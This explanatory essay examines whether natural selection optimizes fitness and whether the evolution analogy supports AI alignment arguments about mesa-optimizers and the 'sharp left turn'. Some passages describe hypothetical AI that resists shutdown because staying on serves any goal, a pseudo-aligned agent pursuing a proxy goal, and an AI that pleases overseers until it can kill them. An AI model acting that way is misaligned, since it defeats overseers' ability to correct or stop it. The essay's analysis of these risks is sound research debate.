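# Is natural selection an optimizer? The dispute over the evolution analogy in AI alignment

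## The evolution analogy and the two arguments that use it

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their developers intend. People who work on it have often compared training an AI to human evolution. In this comparison, evolution optimized early humans for passing on their genes, but humans ended up wanting food, sex, company and much else, and hardly ever wanting to pass on genes as such. An AI may likewise end up with goals other than the one its developers trained it on. Critics reject nearly every part of the comparison, including, for some, the idea that evolution optimizes for anything.

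### Selection, fitness and inclusive fitness

Natural selection is change in the frequency of heritable variants because some variants leave more copies than others. The fitness of a type is the expected number of offspring, or gene copies, it leaves in the next generation. Kaj Sotala (2023) gives the example of peppered moths in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, an essay critical of the analogy. Suppose 1% of a light moth's offspring survive to breed, and survivors have 300 offspring each on average. The light type then has a fitness of 0.01 × 300 = 3. In a sooty city, where birds overlook dark moths, a gene for dark coloring might raise survival to 1.33%, which gives a fitness of 4. If two types with these fitnesses start out equally common, the fitter one makes up almost 90% of the population after seven generations.

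Mean fitness, the average over the whole population, is a different quantity. In the moth case it starts at 3.5 and rises towards 4 as the dark moths become more common, though neither type's own fitness has changed.

An animal can also spread its genes by helping relatives, who carry copies of many of them. The biologist W. D. Hamilton accounted for this in the 1960s with a measure he called inclusive fitness. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) quotes his definition, which starts with an individual's own reproduction and removes whatever is due to the harms and benefits of its social environment. It then adds the individual's effects on its neighbors' reproduction, each multiplied by relatedness, which is one-half for a full sibling, one-quarter for a half-sibling, and one-eighth for a cousin.

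If a bird gives up one surviving chick of its own to help its sister raise three extra chicks, its inclusive fitness changes by −1 + ½ × 3 = +½, so selection favors helping. If it helps a cousin instead, the change is −1 + ⅛ × 3 = −⅝, and selection favors birds that breed for themselves. In general, a trait spreads when *rb* − *c* > 0 (Hamilton's rule), where *r* is relatedness, *b* the benefit to the recipient and *c* the cost to the actor. The three extra chicks are stripped from the sister's inclusive fitness because counting them for both birds would overstate the advantage of helping.

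Hamilton's rule and inclusive fitness are easy to confuse. Birch (2017) says in *The inclusive fitness controversy* that the rule concerns change in a population, whereas inclusive fitness, as Hamilton conceived it, is a property of an individual organism and sums the effects that organism causes. Writers on alignment usually say "inclusive genetic fitness" (IGF) and use the term more loosely than biologists do. Their standard examples are contraception and childlessness, which concern a person's own reproduction and leave out relatives.

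### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced much of the vocabulary of the debate. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of options (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. Whether a system qualifies depends on this internal process, not on its results. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search through options. The optimizer is the person who designed the cap by looking through possible designs.

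Training algorithms meet the definition. The standard one, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly adjusts a neural network's parameters to reduce a computed error. Most networks it produces are more like the bottle cap, in that they perform a task such as classifying images without searching for anything. But a network could in principle learn to plan, predicting the results of several courses of action and picking the one that scores best by its own standard. There would then be two optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and the network it produced the mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they gloss as "below". The base objective is the criterion the base optimizer uses to select among possible systems, and the mesa-objective is the criterion the mesa-optimizer uses to select among possible outputs.

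Developers write the base objective. Nobody writes the mesa-objective, which is simply whatever training found that led to good scores. If the mesa-optimizer plans perfectly, the relation between the two is

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \, \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for its policy, meaning the way it behaves. The base optimizer scores the policy alone. It never scores $O_{\text{mesa}}$ directly, so two networks with different objectives and the same behavior in training get the same score. Inner alignment is agreement between the mesa-objective and the base objective. (Outer alignment is agreement between the base objective and what the developers actually want, which is a separate problem.)

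The paper's toy example is a maze. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes is red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a blue door, in which case its objective has carried over. Or it may navigate just as skillfully to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call an agent that does this pseudo-aligned, because its objective matched the base objective on past training data but differs from it under distribution shift, when the agent meets situations unlike those in training. The failure is worrying because the agent is still good at navigating mazes.

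### What the 2019 paper claims about evolution

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives evolution as a second example of one optimizer producing another. The paper describes evolution as selecting organisms, "to a first approximation", according to their inclusive genetic fitness. Most organisms, such as plants, aren't trying to achieve anything and only follow heuristics that evolution has selected. Human brains also run goal-directed optimization, which lets people do things with no precedent in their evolutionary past, such as building computers. In this analogy, evolution is the base optimizer, fitness is the base objective and brains are mesa-optimizers.

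However, the brain's objective differs from evolution's. People tend not to place explicit value on how common their alleles (gene variants) are in the population, and when they act in novel ways for their own ends, they can do very badly by that measure. The authors give the decision not to have children as a "possible example."

In a footnote to the passage, Hubinger and colleagues write that the situation with evolution is more complicated than their account and that they "do not expect" the analogy "to live up to intense scrutiny." They present it as an evocative analogy and, "to some extent, an existence proof", and promise more careful arguments later in the paper.

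Those arguments mostly concern machine learning directly, though they often refer to evolution. One is that training might favor proxies in an AI because they take less computation to pursue than the objective itself. In the ancestral environment, food, mating and community were good proxies for fitness and far easier to pursue than fitness itself. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Humans don't have to work this out because selection gave them an aversion to pain.

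The authors also note that selection acts on DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, whereas deep learning sets a network's parameters directly. Everything innate in the brain therefore has to pass through what they call an information funnel. The funnel creates pressure to compress the brain's structure, which may favor mesa-optimizers, since a general ability to search can be specified more compactly than a long list of behaviors. It also makes a brain that values fitness hard to specify. Early humans could see food and feel pain, but nothing in their experience revealed DNA, so a built-in concern for fitness would have needed a built-in model of genetics.

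### The inner-misalignment argument

Others have since relied on the analogy more heavily than the footnote allows. Sotala, who goes on to attack the analogy, describes the following argument as frequently repeated. His version omits only the third premise and goes directly from humans to AI.

1. Natural selection optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness.
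3. Training an AI on some objective X resembles selection for fitness in the respects that matter.
4. Therefore, training an AI on X need not produce an AI that pursues X.

The conclusion comes in several strengths, of which "need not" is the weakest. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a forum discussion of the argument, says that alignment "doesn't happen by default". Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a forceful version in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argues that even very hard optimization on an exact, simple criterion does not produce a mind that represents that criterion internally and pursues it in new environments. He adds that this "is what happened in the only case we know about" and that there are deep theoretical reasons to expect it again. He means to rule out proposals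 that assume enough training on a simple concept yields *perfect* inner alignment on that concept.

### The sharp left turn argument

Nate Soares (2022) adds a second argument in *A central AI alignment problem*. He predicts that at some point an AI will begin to generalize far outside its training, well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, and that its alignment will fail to generalize along with its capabilities. He calls this moment the sharp left turn. He does not mean that the AI starts rewriting itself. Humans outstrip every other animal even though they cannot redesign their own brains.

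Soares calls human evolution the "central analogy". Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they could not reason about fitness. Their human descendants can, but that reasoning is not why they eat or have sex. They invented condoms, and would resist anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food. Meanwhile, their abilities grew far beyond anything selection had tested. For example, humans reached the Moon without many generations of selection for rocket engineering.

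In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky describes the same history and stresses how late human behavior diverged from reproductive fitness. By his figures, farming arrived about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year human takeoff and did not immediately cause this divergence. Contraception and much other technology then arrived very quickly by the standards of natural selection, and many of the conditions that had tied human behavior to fitness failed at the same time. An AI might similarly look well aligned for most of its development.

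In premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Selection optimized human ancestors for fitness, and in the ancestral environment their behavior served it.
2. Human capabilities then generalized far beyond that environment, and quickly.
3. Human loyalty to fitness did not generalize with them.
4. The cause was something general about how optimization produces minds, and AI training shares it.
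5. Therefore, when an AI's capabilities generalize far beyond its training, its alignment will by default fail to follow.

The fourth premise contains most of the theory. Soares describes good thinking as an "attractor well". Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to form accurate beliefs and make plans that work, so training tends to pull systems towards the same skills. Those skills don't determine what a system uses them for, and no comparable pull draws it towards the goal its developers prefer. Yudkowsky argues that training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but can't correct a goal that fits every training case and diverges elsewhere, because that goal produces no errors in training. The agent that heads for red things has such a goal.

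Soares adds that growing capability actively damages alignment. He imagines a company that trains its AI, across many video games, to let certain characters remove it from play. The training seems to work, but after the left turn only some of its lessons carry over to the wider world. The AI still avoids wishful thinking, but it no longer accepts shutdown, because a system that plans well will notice that nearly any goal is easier to reach if it stays switched on. A later review of the post, *Sharp Left Turn*, says many readers miss this part and think Soares is reporting a pattern (capabilities have generalized further than alignment) when he is proposing a mechanism. If this is right, critics have to answer the mechanism as well as the history.

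### Illustration, existence proof, evidence

These authors use the same analogy for different purposes. As an illustration, it only has to make the idea of a mesa-optimizer with its own objective easy to understand. The maze with red doors also does this, and nobody objects that the maze is imaginary.

The analogy works as an existence proof only if its claims about evolution are true. If selection optimized for fitness and produced minds that pursue other things, then optimizing hard for X does not always yield a mind that pursues X. One true case is enough to show this, but it doesn't show how common such failures are. Hubinger and colleagues present the analogy as an illustration and, "to some extent", as an existence proof.

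Soares and Yudkowsky also use the analogy as evidence of how likely failure is. Soares calls humans "the one real example of intelligence being developed we have to look at". Yudkowsky expects readers to explain the example away, for instance by saying that gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck than evolution. He answers that such readers give great weight to cases in which no general intelligence emerged and little to the single case in which one did. This argument works only if the facts about humans are right and AI training resembles evolution closely enough for the outcome to carry over. An early commenter on Soares's post objected that any solution to alignment will exploit some difference between building AI and evolution, so we cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one by pointing at humans without examining the differences. Soares grants that people have a better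 chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee the problem and adjust the training.

Disputes over the analogy target different premises. Both arguments begin with the premise that selection optimized humans for fitness. Whether natural selection maximizes anything, and whether it meets the 2019 definition of an optimizer, bears on that premise. Sotala calls it technically incorrect. He also calls the claim that humans do not pursue fitness at least misleading, because people still largely pursue what selection favored in them. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, also denies that humans ended up misaligned with evolution. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that humans are badly misaligned with fitness and that their capabilities took off. He disputes the step from evolution to AI training,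 arguing that both outcomes had causes peculiar to evolution, and concludes that the analogy should not be used even to illustrate how a sharp left turn might happen.

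## Does natural selection maximize anything?

### Is selection an optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues call evolution a base optimizer, but natural selection doesn't meet their own definition of an optimizer. Competition among variants in a population is a search of sorts, but the definition also requires an objective explicitly represented inside the system, and nothing in a population of moths represents fitness. Birds eat some moths and miss others, the survivors breed, and a biologist who counts the offspring afterwards can work out how fit each type was. In SGD, by contrast, someone has to write down the error function before training can start.

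This mismatch probably isn't fatal to the analogy. The inner-misalignment argument needs a process that shapes minds according to some criterion, but it doesn't much matter whether anyone wrote the criterion down. The criterion does have to stay stable long enough for "optimized for fitness" to mean something.

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines optimization by behavior instead. An optimizing system tends to move from a broad set of starting states (the basin of attraction) into a much smaller set of target states, and it keeps doing so after a disturbance. A computer finding the square root of two by gradient descent is one example. If someone overwrites its estimate halfway through, the next steps correct the error and the program still arrives at 1.414. Colliding billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because moving one of them changes where they all come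 to rest. A growing tree is one, since it keeps growing towards full size after losing a branch, even though no separate part of the tree does the optimizing.

Flint doesn't discuss natural selection as an example, but the peppered moths would seem to fit the definition. If survival rates in the sooty city stay fixed, any mixed population moves towards being all dark, and does so again if someone releases more light moths. But the definition requires only that the population reliably move towards the same state, not that fitness be high there. One reviewer of *The ground of optimization* objects that the definition is just the standard one for an attractor in dynamical systems theory, and that it would also cover runaway global warming.

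So selection fails one definition and often passes the other, and neither result tells us whether it maximizes fitness.

### Four things "maximizing fitness" could mean

Biologists disagree about whether natural selection maximizes anything. Ecology textbooks routinely assume that it maximizes fitness, but most population geneticists doubt that the assumption can be justified. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch separates four claims that "selection maximizes fitness" could express. They differ in whose fitness they concern, and in whether they describe where a population settles or which way it moves.

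| | Where populations settle | Which way selection pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | MAX-A: an equilibrium is stable if and only if mean fitness is at a maximum | MAX-B: selection reliably pushes towards higher mean fitness |
| Individual fitness | MAX-C: an equilibrium is stable if and only if every organism has the feasible phenotype that maximizes its own fitness | MAX-D: selection reliably pushes towards such a state |

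(A phenotype is an organism's observable traits, including its behavior.)

The first two claims fit a familiar picture in which populations climb the peaks of a landscape whose height is mean fitness. The picture is accurate in some simple models, where a single gene affects survival only, mating is random and each genotype's fitness is fixed. If any of these assumptions is relaxed, mean fitness is no longer guaranteed to rise. In 1964 P. A. P. Moran constructed a model with two genes in which mean fitness falls over time and the population settles far from any peak. This can happen because an allele spreads if its present carriers do better on average than non-carriers, but sexual reproduction passes it to their offspring in new combinations with other genes, where it may do harm.

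Sickle-cell anemia is a problem for the other two claims. One copy of the sickle-cell allele protects against malaria, and two copies cause the disease. Suppose, for illustration, that people with one copy have a fitness of 1, people with none 0.9, and people with two 0.2. Under random mating the allele settles at a frequency of one-ninth. About 79% of people are then born with no copies, 20% with one and 1% with two. This equilibrium is stable, and mean fitness is as high as random mating allows (0.911), which is consistent with MAX-A. But only a fifth of the population has the best phenotype. It can't become universal, because on average half the children of two one-copy parents have either no copies or two.

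Frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's fitness depends on how common each type is, poses more problems for the claim that natural selection maximizes mean fitness. An allele can spread because its carriers do better than their rivals, even if this lowers everyone's fitness. In some models the population settles at a stable equilibrium where fitness is at a minimum.

### Fisher's theorem and a population that gets worse

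The best-known result on the other side is R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", from 1930. In Birch's simplified version, with separate generations, it reads

$$\Delta_F \bar{W} = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\bar{W}}$$

where $\bar{W}$ is mean fitness and $\sigma_A^2$ is the additive genetic variance in fitness. To get this variance, we first give each allele an average effect, which is roughly how much fitness would change if a randomly chosen individual had one more copy of it. The additive variance is the part of the variation in fitness that we can predict by adding up these effects.

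A variance can't be negative, so the theorem seems to imply that mean fitness never falls. Early readers, including Sewall Wright, who invented the landscape picture, took it roughly this way. But Fisher himself constructed a case in which mean fitness falls. In 1972 George Price offered a reading that removes the contradiction, on which the left-hand side is only a *partial* change. For a single gene, with $P_i$ for the frequency of allele $i$, $\beta_i$ for its average effect, and primes for the next generation, the two quantities are

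$$\Delta \bar{W} = 2\sum_i (P_i'\beta_i' - P_i\beta_i), \qquad \Delta_F \bar{W} = 2\sum_i (P_i' - P_i)\beta_i$$

The first is the total change. The second is the change that would have occurred if the alleles' frequencies had shifted but their effects had stayed the same. The two are equal if the effects do stay the same, but otherwise they can even have opposite signs.

For example, individuals in an asexual population might meet in random pairs and either cooperate or defect. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each, and two defectors have 1 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 and the cooperator has none.

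Suppose that 1% of the population are defectors. A cooperator's fitness is then 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 0 = 2.97, a defector's is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.96, and mean fitness is 2.990. Since defectors leave more offspring, their share rises in one generation to 0.01 × 4.96 / 2.990, or 1.66%. Fisher's partial change is the effect of this shift on mean fitness with each type's fitness held at its old value, which is (0.0166 − 0.01) × (4.96 − 2.97) = +0.013. The theorem gives the same answer, because the variance in fitness (all of it additive in this asexual case) is 0.0392, and dividing it by mean fitness gives 0.0392 / 2.990 = 0.013.

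However, the increase in defectors also lowers the fitness of both types, to an expected 2.950 offspring for a cooperator and 4.934 for a defector. This reduces mean fitness by 0.020, so the total change is −0.007, and mean fitness ends the generation at 2.983.

Mean fitness continues to fall in later generations. If a fraction $p$ of the population defects, mean fitness is $3 - p - p^2$, which falls as $p$ rises, and $p$ always rises because defectors have $2 - p$ more offspring than cooperators do. After nine generations, defectors make up 58% of the population and mean fitness is 2.08. Mean fitness ends at 1, when everyone defects. Fisher's partial change is positive in every generation of this decline.

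Some biologists have read the partial change as the part of the total change in mean fitness that is due to selection. On this reading, selection raises mean fitness while something else lowers it, so MAX-B would still hold. Birch argues against this reading, since selection changes gene frequencies and can thereby change the genes' effects. I find it hard to see what other than selection could lower mean fitness in the game above, where nothing else happens.

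In that game, selection causes both the gain of 0.013 and the loss of 0.020. The philosopher Samir Okasha has suggested a narrower reading, in which the partial change is what selection would do in a constant environment, where the environment includes the rest of the gene pool. Birch replies that selection can't act in a constant environment in cases like this one, because selection itself changes the gene pool.

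### Organisms that behave as if they were maximizing

The all-defector population has the lowest mean fitness the game allows, yet each member is doing the best it can. If one switched to cooperating, it would have 0 offspring instead of 1. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a state in which everyone's behavior is the best response to everyone else's. MAX-C allows for this kind of maximizing, and most defenders of fitness maximization mean something like it.

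The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to put it on a formal footing. Birch describes two conditions that Grafen uses. There is "scope for selection" if some heritable score, possibly a hypothetical one, would change its average in the next generation. There is "potential for positive selection" if some feasible phenotype would be favored if it were present. Grafen proved four links between these conditions and optimal behavior:

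1. If every individual behaves optimally, there is neither scope nor potential.
2. If all are suboptimal to the same degree, there is potential but no scope.
3. If individuals differ in fitness, there is scope, and each gene's frequency changes according to its covariance with fitness.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual behaves optimally.

The proofs assume no mutation, no selection among sperm or eggs, fair inheritance, and individuals who all face the same problem. The 2002 version also excludes social interactions and frequency dependence. A 2006 version includes social interactions by replacing an individual's own fitness with its inclusive fitness, but still excludes frequency dependence.

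Birch accepts the proofs but disputes what they imply about evolution. A population with neither scope nor potential isn't necessarily at a stable equilibrium, and one at a stable equilibrium can have both, as the sickle-cell population does. If everyone carries exactly one sickle-cell allele, the population has neither, since everyone is equally and optimally fit, but this state lasts only one generation. Half the children have no copies or two, and with the fitnesses used above, mean fitness drops from 1 to 0.775. The links also hold when three types beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, even though the population never gets closer to an optimum. Grafen grants that such cases may "call into question the meaning and value of the links."

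Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar theory" relies on mutation, which Grafen's proofs exclude. A population may stop for a while at a point that depends on genetic details, as in the sickle-cell case, until a mutation lets it move on (say, an allele that protects against malaria without causing anemia). Hammerstein argues that the final stop will be a Nash equilibrium. This supports MAX-C in the long run, provided the right mutations turn up and the environment stays the same while they do. Determining whether the environment stayed the same long enough for a given trait requires looking at that trait's history.

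Lehmann and Rousset (2019), in *When do individuals maximize their inclusive fitness?*, also start from the long run, with populations that are uninvadable, meaning that any mutant with a different feasible trait dies out. They show that inclusive fitness in such a population is at a maximum in the best-response sense. But this inclusive fitness is an average over all carriers of an allele in a given class, such as workers or queens. It depends on who their neighbors are, which depends in turn on earlier generations, so an individual can't be said to control it. Under weak selection, the influence of earlier generations is small enough to ignore, and each individual appears to maximize its own inclusive fitness, as long as all the others do the same. Lehmann and Rousset describe this as a first-order approximation.

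Levin and Grafen (2019) argue in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* that an approximation is good enough. They accept that inclusive fitness is well defined only if the effects of social behavior simply add together. If two hunters together catch more than twice what one catches, there is no clear way to divide the extra between them. But suppose an animal already cooperates on some fraction of occasions, and a mutation makes it cooperate slightly more often. A relative with the same mutation will rarely do its extra cooperating on the same occasion, so the mutation's effects add together almost exactly. Levin and Grafen think most populations that biologists study are near equilibrium, where they expect genetic differences in behavior to be this small.

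Levin and Grafen also point out that researchers can use inclusive fitness without knowing any animal's genotype, and that it has guided a large body of successful fieldwork. This is good evidence that inclusive fitness is useful, but weaker evidence that organisms maximize it. As Levin and Grafen say themselves, fieldworkers take maximization as a working hypothesis and usually can't test it.

Hamilton's rule doesn't avoid these problems, even though one version of it holds whatever the biology. In that version, the benefit *b* and the cost *c* are regression coefficients, estimated from how fitness varies with individuals' own genes and their partners'. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) shows that there are many such rules, including one with no social term, and that all of them correctly give the direction of selection. Generality is therefore no reason to prefer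 the classical rule. Its *b* and *c* are meaningful as benefits and costs only if fitness depends on behavior in the way the rule assumes. If it doesn't, they change as the population changes.

The cooperation game is a case of this. If $x$ is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, and $y$ is defined the same way for the partner, an individual's fitness is $1 - x + 4y - xy$. The last term means that cooperation is worth less to a partner who also cooperates. If partners have a relatedness of 0.4, cooperators do better than defectors only while they make up less than a third of the population. The classical rule with fixed *b* and *c* can't describe this, because whether *rb* > *c* doesn't depend on how common cooperators are.

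Organisms can still be well adapted. Birch suggests that if a trait is close to optimal today, the special conditions under which selection maximizes fitness probably held, at least roughly, while it evolved. No general theorem establishes that selection optimized humans for fitness, so anyone using that claim in an alignment argument would need to check it trait by trait.

### How far selection resembles gradient descent

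The arguments also need selection to resemble AI training, and some of the resemblance is mathematical. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes both as

$$\Delta\bar{\theta} = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}$$

Here $\bar{\theta}$ stands for the average traits of a population or the parameters of a network. The force $\mathbf{f}$ is how steeply performance rises with each trait or parameter, $\mathbf{M}$ rescales the step in each direction, $\mathbf{b}$ covers momentum and other biases, and $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ is noise. In plain gradient descent, $\mathbf{M}$ is just a step size. In natural selection, it is the covariance matrix of the traits, so selection can't change a trait that doesn't vary, however advantageous the change would be.

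Frank says that this law "is not an empirical hypothesis". It comes from the Price equation, which divides any change in an average into parts and defines a type's relative fitness as its new share of the population divided by its old one. Any change in shares would therefore fit the law. The shared form is useful for comparing algorithms, but it can't show that selection has an objective in the sense that SGD has one.

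A stricter comparison starts from a simple model of selection. A genome is a list of continuous numbers $x$, and a fixed function $F(x)$ gives its fitness. In each generation an unchanged copy competes with a mutant $x + \varepsilon$, and only one of them survives. Mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction. If the mutant's chance of winning rises smoothly with its advantage, that chance is about $\tfrac{1}{2} + k\,\varepsilon \cdot \nabla F(x)$ for some constant $k$, and the average step is

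$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta x] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\,(\tfrac{1}{2} + k\,\varepsilon \cdot \nabla F(x))\big] = k\sigma^2\,\nabla F(x)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the mutations in each direction. The term with ½ vanishes because opposite mutations cancel out. On average, then, the population climbs the fitness gradient, just as SGD on average descends the error gradient. The match doesn't extend to the noise. A single step here goes in a nearly random direction, whereas the noise in SGD comes from using a sample of the training data.

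Real selection violates all of the model's assumptions, but some violations matter less than others. A larger population makes little difference if each mutation either dies out or takes over before the next one arises. The lack of a fixed fitness function matters more. In the cooperation game, an individual always gains by defecting, so selection follows the gradient towards defection, and the whole population's fitness falls as defection spreads. Something similar can happen in self-play, where an AI trains against copies of itself and every improvement also changes its opponent. In ordinary training on a fixed set of examples, by contrast, the error function doesn't change.

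## Were humans selected for fitness, and have they abandoned it?

### What selection favored

Sotala objects to the first premise because selection has no fixed criterion. Selection on peppered moths favored light coloring, then dark coloring once soot blackened the cities, then light coloring again when the air cleared. On Sotala's view, fitness only measures how strongly selection favors whatever trait is the target at the time, and was never the target itself.

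He imagines a breeder who likes light moths and starts with 100 moths whose color depends on one gene. Of these, 36 have two light alleles, 48 have one light and one dark, and 16 have two dark. All of the first group look light enough to breed, as do 36 of the second and 8 of the third. If each breeding moth contributes 100 gametes (eggs or sperm), the 120 light alleles leave 5,400 copies and the 80 dark ones leave 2,600. The light allele's fitness is therefore 5,400/120 = 45, and the dark allele's is 2,600/80 = 32.5.

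Mean fitness also rises, from 40 copies per allele to about 42 in the next generation, if the moths mate at random and the breeder's taste stays the same. But the breeder wanted light moths, and any other preference would also have given the preferred moths the highest fitness, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was optimizing for fitness. Sotala points out that the equations don't change if birds do the choosing, so he thinks it is more accurate to say that natural selection optimized the moths for a color that suits their surroundings.

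The equations are the same, but nature has no breeder, and leogao, a commenter on the essay, argues that this difference matters. A breeder chooses a color and then decides which moths reproduce, whereas in the wild the favored color depends on the surroundings. If the soot washes off the trees, birds start to spare light moths instead of dark ones, but a breeder who likes light moths keeps picking them whatever color the trees are. Whatever the surroundings, wild moths become more common when their color helps them survive and reproduce. This gives "selected for fitness" a real meaning for wild moths, even though there is no general theorem that selection maximizes fitness.

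Another commenter treats the changing targets as a single conditional one. A species that moves between climates has always been selected for "long fur if cold, short fur if hot", and some animals do have conditional traits like this. With enough conditions, the rule would amount to fitness itself. But a longer rule takes more resources to encode and run, and a species that spends long enough in the cold loses its adaptations to heat. A dragonfly couldn't pursue fitness explicitly because its brain is too small to represent it.

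Sotala's best example of a changing target is a cycle in bacteria. Some bacteria make a toxin that kills their neighbors and an antidote that protects themselves. Making each takes energy, but while these bacteria are rare, the benefit of removing competitors outweighs the energy spent on the toxin. Once they take over, every survivor is immune, so bacteria that make only the antidote do better. When those become the most common, the antidote wastes energy too, and bacteria that make neither spread. These have no defense against the toxin, so bacteria that make both can invade again.

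Leogao compares this to self-play in AI. Early in training, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, might earn rewards for a tactic that beats weak opponents, then stop earning them once its opponents learn to defend. Sotala answers that AlphaGo is at least always rewarded for winning, and that the bacteria are more like a Go program that gets rewarded for losing as soon as it wins consistently. Sotala's comparison seems wrong, because making a toxin is a tactic. The equivalent of losing is leaving fewer copies than one's rivals, and selection doesn't favor that at any point in the cycle.

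Sotala's better point is that AlphaGo's rewards consistently push it towards winning positions, while selection gave humans a mixture of motives, some directly related to reproduction (wanting surviving children) and others only distantly (wanting to make great art). Leogao doubts that AlphaGo has an abstract drive to win and suspects it has many separate drives for different board positions, but admits that this is hard to settle without better tools for looking inside such systems.

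### The weak and strong versions

Leogao thinks the argument doesn't need a stable objective. Some human drives, such as the one behind breathing, more or less dictate the behavior. Others, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, leave people to work out what to do, so they can lead to very different actions when circumstances change. For nearly all of history nobody could eradicate a disease, but people eventually wiped out smallpox without any new motive. Similarly, a worthless goal might lead an AI to please people while they can switch it off and to kill them once they can't.

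In reply, Sotala separates two versions of the argument. He accepts the weak version, in which people keep doing what used to raise fitness even where it no longer does, so an AI trained to pursue X in one context may not pursue X in another. He rejects the strong version, in which human behavior has become completely divorced from what selection favored, so we have strong reason to expect an AI to depart so far from its training goal that the goal is practically unrecognizable. He interprets the passages he criticizes from Soares and Yudkowsky as making the strong version. Leogao answers that the weak version is the whole argument and is enough to predict a very sharp left turn.

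Much of the remaining disagreement is about how far humans have changed. Sotala says ancient people would understand most of what we do. We can still follow the motives of characters in Homer, and people who had lost relatives to a disease would probably cheer the doctors who ended it. He thinks we would generally be happy with an AI whose drives carried over to new situations this well.

I don't think this comparison works. Ancient people share our drives, so their approval of us is like an early version of an AI approving of a later version. In the analogy, developers correspond to natural selection, and they want to know whether the AI still does what they trained it to do.

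Sotala can reply that selection really targeted traits such as caring about one's children, which people still have. He takes this as weak evidence for optimism, because humans kept the traits that selection favored even as their abilities grew. He thinks an AI trained on human values, without competing aims, might keep those values even more reliably. He also warns against relying on analogies, and says that some more direct arguments do seem worrying.

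One difficulty is that Sotala identifies the targets of selection by looking at the motives people ended up with. The forum user TekhneMakre makes a similar complaint in the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. If whatever a search produced counts as its target, misalignment is impossible by definition. Developers also can't select directly for caring about human values, because training scores only behavior.

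If selection had no stable objective, humans are not an example of what happens when a process trains a mind on one. That would remove evidence pessimists have relied on, without supporting optimism. Soares grants that evolution can't want anything, but says this doesn't improve the situation. An AI might likewise find human wishes too incoherent to count as clear goals, and might not care about them even if they were clear.

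### Did people ever pursue fitness?

Sotala objects to the second premise on the grounds that people never had the devotion to reproduction they supposedly lost. People limited their families, often by infanticide, long before modern contraception, which Yudkowsky lists among the technologies that broke the link between human behavior and fitness. Sotala quotes anthropological reports that the Ache, a foraging people in Paraguay, disposed of about a fifth of their children, and that 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide during one period of fieldwork.

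Foragers, who have to carry and feed children who contribute little until well into their teens, tend to have smaller families than farmers, who can put children to work. Sotala concludes that selection gave people many desires, including for sex, having children and looking after them, and a way of weighing those desires that depends on circumstances. On this account, people who choose not to have children are using the same weighing process as their ancestors. They are also a minority. In a 2022 study he cites, 22% of those polled neither had children nor wanted any.

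The infanticide figures are weaker evidence than they look. A mother who can carry only one small child may raise more children to adulthood by not keeping a second, so infanticide could have raised her fitness. That explanation is much less plausible for a well-off couple today who could easily raise a third child but decide not to. Leogao accepts that people still have their old drives, but says the problem is that these drives now lead to fewer children.

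Worldwide, people still have just enough children to replace themselves. A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment* puts the rate at 2.3 children per woman, slightly above the 2.1 often quoted for a stable population. The commenter notes that many developed countries are below 2.1, but expects groups with more children to replace those with fewer, which would bring behavior back in line with fitness. Another commenter replies that people with the most freedom to choose are having the fewest children, and that culture may change faster than selection can respond.

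### How to score humans

Soares addresses the second premise with a thought experiment. Suppose someone offered to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with mechanical reasoning that served your fitness better. Soares would refuse, though something that cared only about fitness would accept. He also asks whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by an entity that used your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. Most people love their children, but would presumably still love them if the children somehow stopped having genomes.

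This would not surprise biologists who study behavior. Since the late 1980s, evolutionary psychologists, following Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, have rejected the idea that animals or people make decisions by maximizing fitness. They describe minds as collections of adaptations to particular problems, such as finding food or choosing a mate.

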